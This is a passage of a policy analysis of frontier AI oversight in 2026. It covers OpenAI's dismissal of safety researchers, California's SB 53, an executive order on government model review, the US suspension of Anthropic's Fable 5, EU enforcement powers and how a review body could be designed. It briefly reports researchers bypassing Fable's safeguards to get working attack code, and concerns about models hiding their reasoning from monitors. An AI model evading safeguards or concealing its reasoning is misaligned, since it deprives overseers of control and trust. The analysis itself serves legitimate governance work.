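OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond what they described in their public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* adds OpenAI's claim that they broke the rules more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators. OpenAI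 told the Journal that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings. It also said Wang's access to the inbox was not itself a problem, which makes it harder to tell what the problem was.

Nobody disputes that the three had pressed safety concerns inside the company, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, or that some of them used disappearing messages. The public still doesn't know which documents or facts they supposedly mishandled, who spoke to The Information, or whether OpenAI would have dismissed less outspoken employees for the same conduct. The dismissals followed both their criticism and the leak, so the timing does little to show which one led to them.

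On 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November, but individual members of Congress can't force a company to reply, and no reply appears to be public. None of the three appears to have sued. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, mainly over how it tested its agents and what it told the public.

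### How would SB 53 apply?

If one of the three researchers sued under SB 53, a court would first have to decide whether that researcher was a covered employee. All three probably were, because they worked on safety and two of them helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

The court would also ask what they reported and to whom. Balesni's conversations with a board member and a senior executive might well count, if either had authority over him. Korbak's complaint to colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access might also count, if any of them had the authority the law requires.

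It is less clear whether the law covers the subject of the warnings. A model doesn't hurt anyone by hiding its reasoning, but doing so makes other failures harder to catch. A judge might accept this as a danger of a model evading control, or might find it too general to be "specific and substantial". OpenAI would probably say that the researchers feared where the industry was heading, not anything the company was doing.

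Korbak's account of what OpenAI told him could weaken his case. Since METR isn't a protected recipient, SB 53 might allow a dismissal for how he communicated with it, even though communicating with it was his job. He would have to show that his warnings inside the company were a contributing factor in his dismissal.

If he managed that, OpenAI would need to produce the policy, evidence of what he did, and probably evidence of how it treated others who did the same. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If many of his colleagues used them and kept their jobs, OpenAI would find it hard to rely on his use of them. But if its records showed that details of an unreleased design had left the company, it could well win.

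### Can a company keep its secrets and hear bad news?

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs from competitors, and Anthropic keeps model architecture off limits even to METR because of the high risk of leaks. A leak could also defeat the researchers' purpose, because publishing a technique that makes models both stronger and harder to monitor would help other companies copy it. A company also can't check what was in an automatically deleted message, and an innocent employee loses evidence that might have cleared her.

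A list of approved contacts, like the one in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, gives the company the most control. It also makes the rules clear, which the three researchers had asked for in a letter, quoted by thezvi, that urged OpenAI to explain how staff may work with outside safety groups. But if the company chooses the contacts, the list may not include the engineer who ran the 30 missing tests.

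Private interviews are more likely to reach her, provided the evaluator decides whom to see. If it interviews 40 people, their managers can't easily tell who mentioned the tests. The secrets also stay within a small group, because the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement. Legislators could strengthen this arrangement by expanding SB 53's list of protected recipients to include evaluators that a developer has let in. The developer could still put some subjects off limits, but it couldn't dismiss an employee for telling the evaluator that a permitted file was incomplete.

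That wouldn't have been enough for Korbak, Balesni and Wang, because they were worried about model architecture. If a developer won't let its evaluators learn about a model's design, staff who think the design is dangerous need a protected channel to a regulator. SB 53 provides one for covered employees, and it exempts their reports from California's public records law. However, the Institute for Law & AI warns that the attorney general needs more specialised expertise to assess such reports and has no clear mandate to intervene if the developer hasn't broken a law.

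Written reasons would help after an employee has been dismissed. A developer that dismisses someone who works on safety could have a week to tell her in writing which rule she broke, when and how, and to send a confidential copy to the board's safety committee. OpenAI could have done this for Korbak without exposing any secrets, since he already knew what he had told METR. A dishonest company could still write down a pretext, but it would have more trouble replacing a weak reason with a better one after she sued. An honest company would benefit too. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and OpenAI has so far not explained which conversations are safe.

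## What happens when the government is the reviewer?

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI gave it access. A government doesn't need a company's permission, because it can order the company to hand over evidence and punish it for refusing. It can compare a model's capabilities against classified intelligence, such as which weaknesses in the power grid a hostile state already knows about. It can also forbid the company to release the model.

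Officials can use these powers badly or for their own ends. In May 2026 Hatheway warned that a federal review run by intelligence officials and influenced by the industry would be no better than leaving decisions to a few executives. A month later the US government took a frontier model off the market without publishing a standard or giving reasons.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a review of models with advanced hacking abilities:

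1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", using classified tests.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

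All of this is voluntary. The order expressly doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and it creates no rights enforceable in court. An earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the public then has to wait. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might never qualify.

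### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios report that officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. This applied even to foreign nationals who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real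 time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story. The administration and Anthropic have since given very different accounts. The administration's comes mainly from unnamed officials in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic's comes from people close to the company in the same story and from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

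| Question | Administration's account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic cooperate? | It brushed off the first warnings and lost officials' trust | Officials asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes and gave no details; it never refused to fix a problem |
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | It found a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |

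The second question matters more. In the invented example, a release brings society $4 billion over 20 weeks, so a 19-day suspension would cost about $540 million. The suspension would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than about 0.005 percentage points. The order may easily have reduced the risk by that much if anyone could have used Fable to hack as well as Mythos can, but it achieved almost nothing if the bypass revealed only what older models could already find.

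Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives some evidence for the company's side. Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable to write working attack code for one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Someone with Amazon's report could check this, but neither Amazon nor the government appears to have published its findings.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When a member asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing office. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because strong safeguards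 can still have a dangerous gap. The government could settle the matter by publishing even a short summary of CAISI's findings.

Lutnick let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks suspicious requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless programming work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards. So the order got results. Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers can't tell from that what they would have to do to avoid such an order.

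### An export law used to recall a product

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for computer chips bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Applying one to an AI model raised at least two legal problems.

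The first question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who asks Fable a question gets an answer but not the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the export control office did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let the office regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the office can't do so yet.

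The second problem is that Lutnick's letter restricted foreigners from all countries, while the rule he cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might reply that access could eventually transfer the technology, because a foreign laboratory could send Fable a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. But engineers can also reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version customers run, and the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and found its legal authority plausible, though he thought the facts were unclear.

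An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the ordinary rules for challenging a federal agency. A challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and can't simply argue that the decision was unreasonable.

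Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, the Department of War had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a sanction that discouraged government contractors from using its models. The digital rights group EFF says the department did this because Anthropic resisted demands to use its models for autonomous killing and for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the sanction. On the other hand, Amazon's report gave officials a specific reason to worry about Fable, and they soon restricted a model from OpenAI too. Written reasons would have helped outsiders judge whether the suspicion was right, and would have protected any officials who had acted in good faith.

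### How voluntary is the review?

OpenAI said in early June that it would comply with the executive order (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked for this (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step towards wider release, and the restriction lasted about two weeks.

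OpenAI doesn't appear to have received an order like Lutnick's, but it had just seen one take a competitor's best model off the market. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. A developer may legally decline a review, but it has to consider that the government might then restrict its models.

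Hyperdimensional had called the order a disguised licensing system from the start, and predicted in June that officials would refuse every public release until they had a safety standard. The prediction was too pessimistic, because Fable returned and GPT-5.6 became widely available before the framework was due in August. But if officials can approve releases without a published standard, they can also refuse them.

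Officials also gained influence over who gets a model early. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) reported roughly 100 approved organisations and found no published criteria for joining them. A hospital group that isn't on the list can't find out why, and a developer that has quarrelled with the administration may worry about which of its customers will be approved.

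### The secret framework

The White House said it had finished the detailed framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline. It wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. No public version appears to have followed, even after the voluntary White House Accord later that month.

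Secrecy may also affect competition, because a company that knows the rules can prepare for them during training. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the government to publish the framework, which the big companies have read and most open-source developers haven't.

The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats a few details of the framework that leaked to Axios. The framework reportedly exempts open-source models and limits how a developer's own staff can use a new model during the 30-day review. The order doesn't mention internal use. The exemption would be a serious gap if an open model became as capable as Mythos, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

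### Testers without a veto

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work within Britain's science ministry. Neither can force a developer to hand over a model or stop it from releasing one, so their judgements are advisory.

A developer has less reason to hide a problem from a tester that has no power to punish the company, and government testers can work with classified information that METR may not see. A British institute can also give a second opinion when people distrust American officials' motives.

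Anthropic says it worked with the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. CAISI had no power to clear the model, although the think tank CEPA describes Fable as "reviewed and cleared" by the government. The tests therefore gave Anthropic no protection when Lutnick objected three days later. Developers would gain more from early testing if officials had to cite new evidence before acting against a model that had passed.

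Outsiders now learn less from CAISI's work. Days after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Hyperdimensional adds that officials fired CAISI's newly hired head within days and that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring.

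### The European Commission's powers

The EU wrote its reviewer's powers into law before anyone used them. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models in four ways:

- It can request documents and information. Each request has to give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.
- It can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an interface or even to source code.
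- It can tell a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine a developer that breaks the rules, refuses access to a model, supplies misleading information or ignores one of these measures.

A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. It can also see the Commission's preliminary findings and answer them before the Commission can fine it. The Commission has to give reasons for its decisions, and the developer can challenge the decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

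In an emergency, the Commission could act first and hear the developer afterwards. If Amazon had taken its report to the Commission, officials who believed the administration's account of the bypass would probably have used this exception. Whether a developer is heard before the Commission acts therefore depends largely on how readily the Commission and the courts accept that a case is urgent.

The EU's system covers more kinds of risk than the American order, including biological weapons and loss of control. But developers don't need approval to launch a model in Europe. Under the Code of Practice, they give officials a report before launch, and the Commission uses most of its powers to review models afterward. The American system can give government testers access to a model a month earlier.

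The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine, a formal model evaluation or a market restriction under these powers yet. It has had them for only a few months and may have requested information in private. We can therefore only compare what American officials did in a real case with what European law requires on paper.

### One checklist for both

| Safeguard | United States in 2026 | European Commission |
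|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | No. The threshold is classified and the framework is secret | Yes, though "systemic risk" leaves room for judgement |
| Deadlines | Up to 30 days of access before partners get the model. None for public release or for lifting an export order | Yes for requests and hearings. No general limit on an evaluation |
| Reasons | Lutnick's letter gave none for the restrictions | Required by law |
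| Appeal | None under the executive order. A lawsuit against an export order is possible but difficult | To the EU's courts |
| Legislative scrutiny | Letters and hearings after the event | Parliament can question the Commission, which has to report on how the Act is working |

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress tried to scrutinise the Fable order. On 18 June they sent Lutnick twelve questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence and criteria he had used, whether other public models had the same ability, what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted, and who would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June and offered to meet in a classified setting. No answer appears to be public.

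At the July hearing, Kessler said that no other department had reviewed the order, and that the law didn't require such a review for this kind of letter. If Commerce had applied the usual procedure for licences, officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments would have had to agree. Getting their agreement might have taken too long on 12 June, but they could have reviewed the order during the following week.

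### Can the rules be public if the tests are secret?

The government has good reasons to keep some things secret. If the NSA published its tests, developers could train models to do well on those tests without making them safer. Hostile states could also learn which attacks the United States fears most.

De Mooy accepts that the tests should stay classified but argues that the thresholds don't have to. For decades, American export rules have listed the encryption key lengths and hardware speeds that make a product subject to control, while the government has kept its assessment methods secret. She thinks the government could publish equivalent thresholds for AI.

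Finding an equivalent is harder than this suggests, because anyone can check the length of an encryption key, but no such number exists for skill at hacking. The usual substitute is the computing power used in training. Developers know that figure in advance, but they can stay just below the threshold or make a model much more capable afterwards with relatively cheap extra training. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

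A definition in words could also work. OpenAI has published its definition of a "Critical" cybersecurity model without telling anyone how to carry out an attack, and the NSA could do the same. Developers whose models are near the threshold would still be uncertain, but the executive order already lets them ask whether a model qualifies.

Officials could also reveal that a review took place, how long it lasted and how it ended. De Mooy wants yearly figures on all three. She also wants the developer to be free to release the model when the review's time limit expires, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. Officials could keep classified details from the public and still share them with Congress, where members of the intelligence committees routinely see secret material.

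### Bills that would put review into law

Several proposals in Congress would write parts of this system into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency and security testing, and an Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. De Mooy also mentions an AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. None appears to have become law, and none, as described in these sources, would set out how officials may block a release and how a developer could appeal.

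An article in War on the Rocks goes further and proposes that Congress create a review agency. The government would have to prove its case with an independently confirmed finding and put its decision in writing. An order would lapse if officials missed a deadline, and courts could review the decision.

Putting the burden of proof on the government would make an order like Lutnick's much harder to issue on a weak case. But the developer holds most of the evidence about its model and could win by being slow to share it. The agency would need the power to demand test results before a release, and any deadline should be counted from the day the developer hands them over.

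## How should a body with power to stop a decision be built?

Commerce officials stopped Fable 5 without a published standard. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but its members are OpenAI's own directors. No frontier developer yet needs approval from an outside body that follows published rules.

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues divided the design of a review body into five choices: its responsibilities, legal form, members, decision rules and resources. They were considering boards that AI companies might create for themselves, and they expected many companies to oppose giving such a board binding power. A legislature would face the same choices but could also compel companies to take part.

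### Responsibilities and legal form

A review body could advise the directors, oversee releases, help with risk assessments, check the company's risk management, interpret its principles or hear from whistleblowers. A body that can stop a release should probably not help write that release's risk assessment, because it would be judging its own work. Hearing from whistleblowers is more compatible with that power, but Schuett and colleagues warn that this role is delicate and could easily make things worse.

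The Hugging Face attack is a clear reason to let the body stop other decisions as well as releases. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff will use them. Each kind of decision added takes up the reviewers' time, so the list should be short. It might include releases of models above a danger threshold, wide internal use of those models, tests without the usual safeguards, and changes to the safety framework.

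The body can be part of the company or separate from it. Employees who serve on an internal committee know whom to ask, but managers can dissolve the committee, and its members may risk their careers if they argue against a profitable launch. A separate organisation could serve several developers, which would spread the cost and build experience, but it would take longer to learn how each company works.

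A company can bind itself by contract to follow an outside body's decisions. Schuett and colleagues think the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability for breach of contract. If a release is worth $2 billion and the penalty is $100 million, a company that cares only about money will pay and launch. To prevent this, the contract would need a much larger penalty, or a clause that makes it easier for a court to order the company to wait.

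A statute would be stronger. Thomas wants Congress to create a private body that binds all frontier developers, with a federal agency supervising it. He prefers this to an ordinary regulator partly because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, while only the private body's own board could remove its members. But under US constitutional law, a private body's rules can't take effect without government approval, so a hostile agency could still obstruct it.

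### Members, votes and money

The company's directors can appoint the body's first members themselves or set up a committee to find them. Schuett and colleagues favour a committee in many cases, and think the body will be more independent if it then chooses its own new members. But such a body may keep choosing people who agree with it.

Thomas would require a candidate to win a majority of the members whom developers elect and a majority of the independent members, who would outnumber the developers' members by two or three. This should produce people whom both groups respect, although either group could keep a seat empty by rejecting every candidate. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, by contrast, in many cases approves each member of the outside assessors' teams.

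Members also need protection after they join. Thomas proposes staggered terms of more than four years, so nobody can replace the whole board at once. Schuett and colleagues would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, and never because of how a member decided a case.

None of the outside boards they found required full-time work. A few meetings a year would hardly be enough to judge a frontier model, but few experts will give up their jobs to serve full-time. Thomas separates the members, who would need judgement and a good understanding of AI, from a permanent technical staff, who would run the tests. He puts a good engineer's pay at roughly $1 million a year.

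Voting rules can change the result. If a body of nine has a quorum of five and decides by a majority of those present, three votes could be enough to stop a release. If a stop always needs five votes, every absence makes it harder to stop a release. The body must also be able to call its own meetings, because a company in trouble may not want to call one.

A company that pays the body directly can threaten to stop paying. Paying into a trust several years ahead makes that harder. Thomas would instead charge the firms that supply computing power, within upper and lower limits set by statute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends putting multiyear funding and access to models, including internal ones, in the same agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw one of them.

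Information is harder for a review body to get than money, because a company can leave it out, send it late or bury it in long documents. Schuett and colleagues expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance providers, but most developers' safety frameworks don't provide for internal audit. A review body for AI would need the right to demand records and talk to staff in private.

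### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019 to review decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust and appoints the trustees. The trust funds a separate company, which has contracts with the board's members. In 2023 the budget was $20 million a year, and Meta had paid for several years in advance.

A special committee chose the Oversight Board's first members. The board's own membership committee now picks new ones after a background check, and the public can suggest names. Members work part-time for three-year terms, which they can renew twice. The board has 20 members, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026).

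The Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts are binding. Its recommendations about Meta's policies are advisory, but Meta has to respond to them. In July 2026, two board members reported more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations (Yoshino and Lemos 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). By the board's own count, Meta had adopted roughly 75 percent of the recommendations in whole or in part.

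That is a respectable record, but the percentage weights small clarifications and major reforms equally, and it includes partial adoptions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. The Oversight Board had no power to stop this. In April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without saying whether it had studied their effect on human rights.

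A developer could obey a review body's decision on every release and then rewrite the safety framework that the body applies. Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause by changing its own policy. A review body for AI therefore needs either a veto over changes to the framework or its own standard.

Yoshino and Lemos want standards that a company can't change "out of day-to-day convenience". These could be promises the company has already made, or an outside source such as international human rights law. They also ask for:

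- funding that the company can't revoke
- members from around the world, with fixed, staggered terms, whom nobody can remove without cause
- a defined remit and a duty to act
- published decisions with reasons
- a clear line between binding decisions and advice, with a public response from the company to both

Yoshino and Lemos praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as innovative but complain that its trustees serve terms of only one year and that it works in near-total secrecy. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, their colleague Suzanne Nossel criticises Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its model Claude should behave, as being about "vibes, not rights". Yoshino and Lemos add that it has no enforcement mechanism. Nossel returned to the design of AI oversight in *Tying Tech to the Mast* (September 2026), again drawing on her experience as a board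 member.

The Oversight Board's members have a stake in this subject. According to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*, the board has been open about wanting to work for other companies, but none had publicly shown interest by July 2026. The proposals still make sense, and most would also suit a body that a legislature creates.

### How a release differs from a post

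Yoshino and Lemos accept that content moderation is different from AI governance but think that many of the structural principles carry over. The principles about funding and tenure probably do. The procedure needs more changes:

| | Ruling on a post | Decision on a release |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The post, which members can read | Tests and records inside the company |
| Timing | Usually after publication | Before release |
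| Cost of wrongly allowing it | A harmful post stays online | Possibly severe, permanent harm |
| Cost of wrongly stopping it | A post stays offline until the board corrects the mistake | Many people wait for a useful product |
| Standard | Meta's rules and human rights law | No agreed level of acceptable risk |
| Choice of cases | A few examples from a vast number | Every decision above the threshold |

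Meta's Oversight Board can choose a typical case and hope that its reasoning guides thousands of others. *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a Lawfare podcast episode, discusses whether an institution like this can provide meaningful oversight at the scale of AI. A body that reviews model releases has a manageable number of cases, but precedent is less useful to it, because a ruling that one model's safeguards were good enough doesn't mean they will hold against a more capable model.

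The lack of a standard is a bigger problem. Human rights law covers speech in detail but has very little on what chance of a biological attack is acceptable. Without a standard, reviewers would have to invent one in each case, and developers would face the same uncertainty that the secret American framework creates.

### Can directors give the decision away?

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts a company's business under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's certificate of incorporation (the founding document it files with the state) provides otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so a shareholder could argue that a contract giving outsiders a veto over releases takes away a power that belongs to the board.

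The investment bank Moelis & Company faced a similar argument. In 2014 it signed an agreement that gave its founder, Ken Moelis, extensive rights over how the company was run, including the right to approve many of its actions in advance. A pension fund sued in 2023, and in a series of decisions Delaware's Court of Chancery found the agreement invalid on its face, as DLA Piper's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Moelis decisions* (2026) explains.

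Delaware's legislature quickly changed the law. Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* describes the new section 122(18), which confirms that a board can grant rights to stockholders by contract. Under it, a company can promise a stockholder that it will not take a specified action without the consent of a particular person or body.

Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling on 20 January 2026, but only because the pension fund had waited too long to sue, according to Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the agreement was valid or address the substance of the new section, as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reins In Moelis on Procedure,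 Not Policy* concludes that case law hasn't settled the limits on such agreements.

A developer that wants to give an outside body a veto therefore has three main routes:

- It can write the veto into its certificate of incorporation. This looks safest, because section 141(a) expressly allows exceptions there. Directors and stockholders would normally have to approve the change, and they could later vote to remove it.
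- It can sign a contract with a stockholder under section 122(18). OpenAI's arrangement seems to fit, since the Foundation owns part of the business and a contract gives the Foundation's committee an approval right. Another developer could give one share to a trust and sign a similar contract with it.
- It can sign a contract with a body that owns no shares. This is the riskiest, because section 122(18) covers contracts with stockholders. A narrow contract would probably be easier to defend, much as a loan agreement can forbid a borrower to sell a factory without the lender's consent.

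None of these routes frees directors from their duty to act in good faith. If a statute banned certain releases without approval, directors wouldn't be giving away any power, because they have no right to authorise an illegal release.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is very good at hacking. The developer answers to a body with nine members and a technical staff. The dates and numbers below are invented, but a real body would need to settle its own in advance.

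| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's tests put the model above a published threshold, and the developer notifies the body |
| 10 | The developer submits its evidence file |
| 12 | The staff find that 30 test results are missing |
| 15 | The developer supplies them, and a 28-day deadline starts |
| 15–36 | The staff repeat some of the tests and interview employees |
| 36 | Members and the developer receive the staff's findings, and the developer can reply |
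| 40 | Eight members meet and vote five to three to stop the release |
| 47 | The body publishes its reasons |
| 50 | The developer appeals |
| 60 | A separate panel decides the appeal |
| 100 | The stop ends unless the members vote to renew it |

Test results from either the developer or an outside evaluator should be able to start a review, and so should any three members of the body. If only the developer's own tests could start one, the developer would have a reason to test less thoroughly. Minor updates shouldn't need a review unless they loosen a safeguard.

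The **evidence file** lists every test the developer ran, including those that went badly. It also describes recent incidents, the safeguards, any written objections from staff and the developer's reasons for going ahead. A named person signs it. Thomas suggests that safety officers who approve evaluations could need a licence from the industry body, and that losing it would be a serious penalty for a false signature.

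The 28-day deadline starts only when the file is complete. The staff get two days to say what is missing, so they can't keep delaying the start. A developer could save time by sending parts of the file before training ends.

**Quorum and vote.** Six members must attend, and a stop needs five votes. This makes a stop difficult when several members are away, so members should be able to join remotely at short notice.

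Suppose a nine-member body needs five votes to decide, and four members vote to stop a release, three vote to allow it, one abstains and one is absent. The body has reached no decision. If the release then goes ahead, a developer benefits when the body is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticizes a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI on these grounds, because the proposal would let developers release a model if the testers missed their deadline. If the release is stopped instead, the body can block a model without giving reasons.

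When the body fails to decide, a reasonable compromise is to base the outcome on how dangerous the model is. Most models could go ahead, with a public notice of the failure. A model above the highest threshold would have to wait while the appeal panel takes the case and decides it within ten days.

**Emergency exception.** A developer may need to give hospitals a new model at once because attackers are already exploiting a flaw that the model can fix. The chair and one other member could allow this for two weeks, for named users only. They could also stop a test or internal deployment for 72 hours. Either order would lapse unless the full body confirmed it.

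The body should publish its reasons for each decision, including the main evidence and what the developer could change to get a different decision. It should also publish how each member voted, and members who disagreed can publish their own reasons. Details that would help an attacker should go into a confidential annex for the supervising agency.

**Appeal.** The release stays blocked while the appeal panel considers whether the members overlooked evidence or exceeded their powers. After that, the developer can go to court. In Thomas's design, an appeal goes to the body's board, the federal supervisor and then a court. If only developers could appeal, only wrongful stops would be reviewed, so three dissenting members or a public advocate should be able to appeal an approval.

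**Expiry.** An end date prevents a temporary stop from becoming permanent through neglect. But legislators can make a stop so hard to obtain and renew that officials rarely use it. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated. To halt a model's training, the government would need the commerce secretary's personal approval and would have to prove to one court in Washington, D.C., that the risk was imminent and that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and renewing it would require proving everything again.

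Wiblin, a critic of the draft, doubts that even a credible 10 percent chance of human extinction within the next year would clearly qualify. The developer holds most of the evidence, so it seems fairer to make the developer show at renewal that something has changed.

### Does a second reviewer help?

Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of dangerous releases and wrongly stops 10 percent of safe ones. A second reviewer has the same error rates, and either of them can stop a release. If their errors are independent, a dangerous release gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of cases. But both must now approve a safe release, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of cases, so they stop 19 percent of safe releases.

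| Arrangement | Dangerous releases that get through | Safe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Either of two can stop it, independent errors | 4% | 19% |
| Either can stop it, but the second copies the first half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Either can stop it, identical errors | 20% | 10% |
| Both must agree to stop it, independent errors | 36% | 1% |
| Majority of nine, independent errors | About 2% | About 0.1% |

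The value of the second veto depends on how common dangerous releases are and how much harm a wrongful stop does. If 20 of 1,000 releases are dangerous and the reviewers' errors are independent, the second reviewer catches 3.2 more dangerous releases on average but also stops 88 more safe ones, or about 28 for each extra dangerous release caught.

In the invented example from earlier, a safe release is worth $4 billion to society. If every wrongful stop were permanent, the second veto would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did more than about $110 billion of expected harm. If a wrongful stop instead caused a four-week delay that cost $800 million, that threshold would fall to about $22 billion. Quick appeals and expiry dates therefore make a second veto easier to justify by shortening wrongful stops.

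A second reviewer adds nothing if it makes the same errors as the first. This is a risk because both may rely on the same company file and the same tests. Just Security has published a proposal for layers of oversight, including independent boards, watchdog groups, academic laboratories and councils of users. These groups would add the most if they looked at different evidence. One might repeat the tests while another interviews staff.

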